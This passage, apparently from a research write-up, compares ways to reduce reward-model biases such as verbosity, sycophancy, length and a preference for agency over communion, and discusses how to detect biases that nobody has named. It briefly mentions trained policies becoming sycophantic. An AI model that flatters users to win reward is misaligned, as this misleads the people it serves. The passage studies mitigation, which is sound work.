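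BiasReducer comes closer because its evaluation included trained policies, in which verbosity and sycophancy both fell while quality held up. It can also edit confidence and hedging, the features involved in the TriviaQA result. But its main policy results don't measure confidence or factual accuracy, where the length penalty caused harm. Running the TriviaQA test on the same policies would fill that gap.

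### Biases that nobody has named

Both editing methods require someone to identify the bias first. A difference-of-means probe requires pairs of answers that differ in the feature. BiasReducer chooses its edits automatically, but only from its seven attributes, which don't include a preference for agency over communion. Someone would have to add a measurement for that preference, such as the word lists that Christian and colleagues used, and then check that removing it did not strengthen another bias. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own tests, which can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

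An ensemble can reduce a bias that nobody has identified, as long as its members don't all share it. More preference data can also help, as when it closed part of the gap between Llama and Gemma, though the data may add other preferences. To find unknown biases, a developer could collect the answers on which separately pretrained reward models disagree most and look for what those answers have in common. That search would miss any preference that all the backbones share, such as the one for lists in the T5 models, because it causes no disagreement. Finding a shared preference would require comparing the models' judgments with human ones, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for length and jargon.
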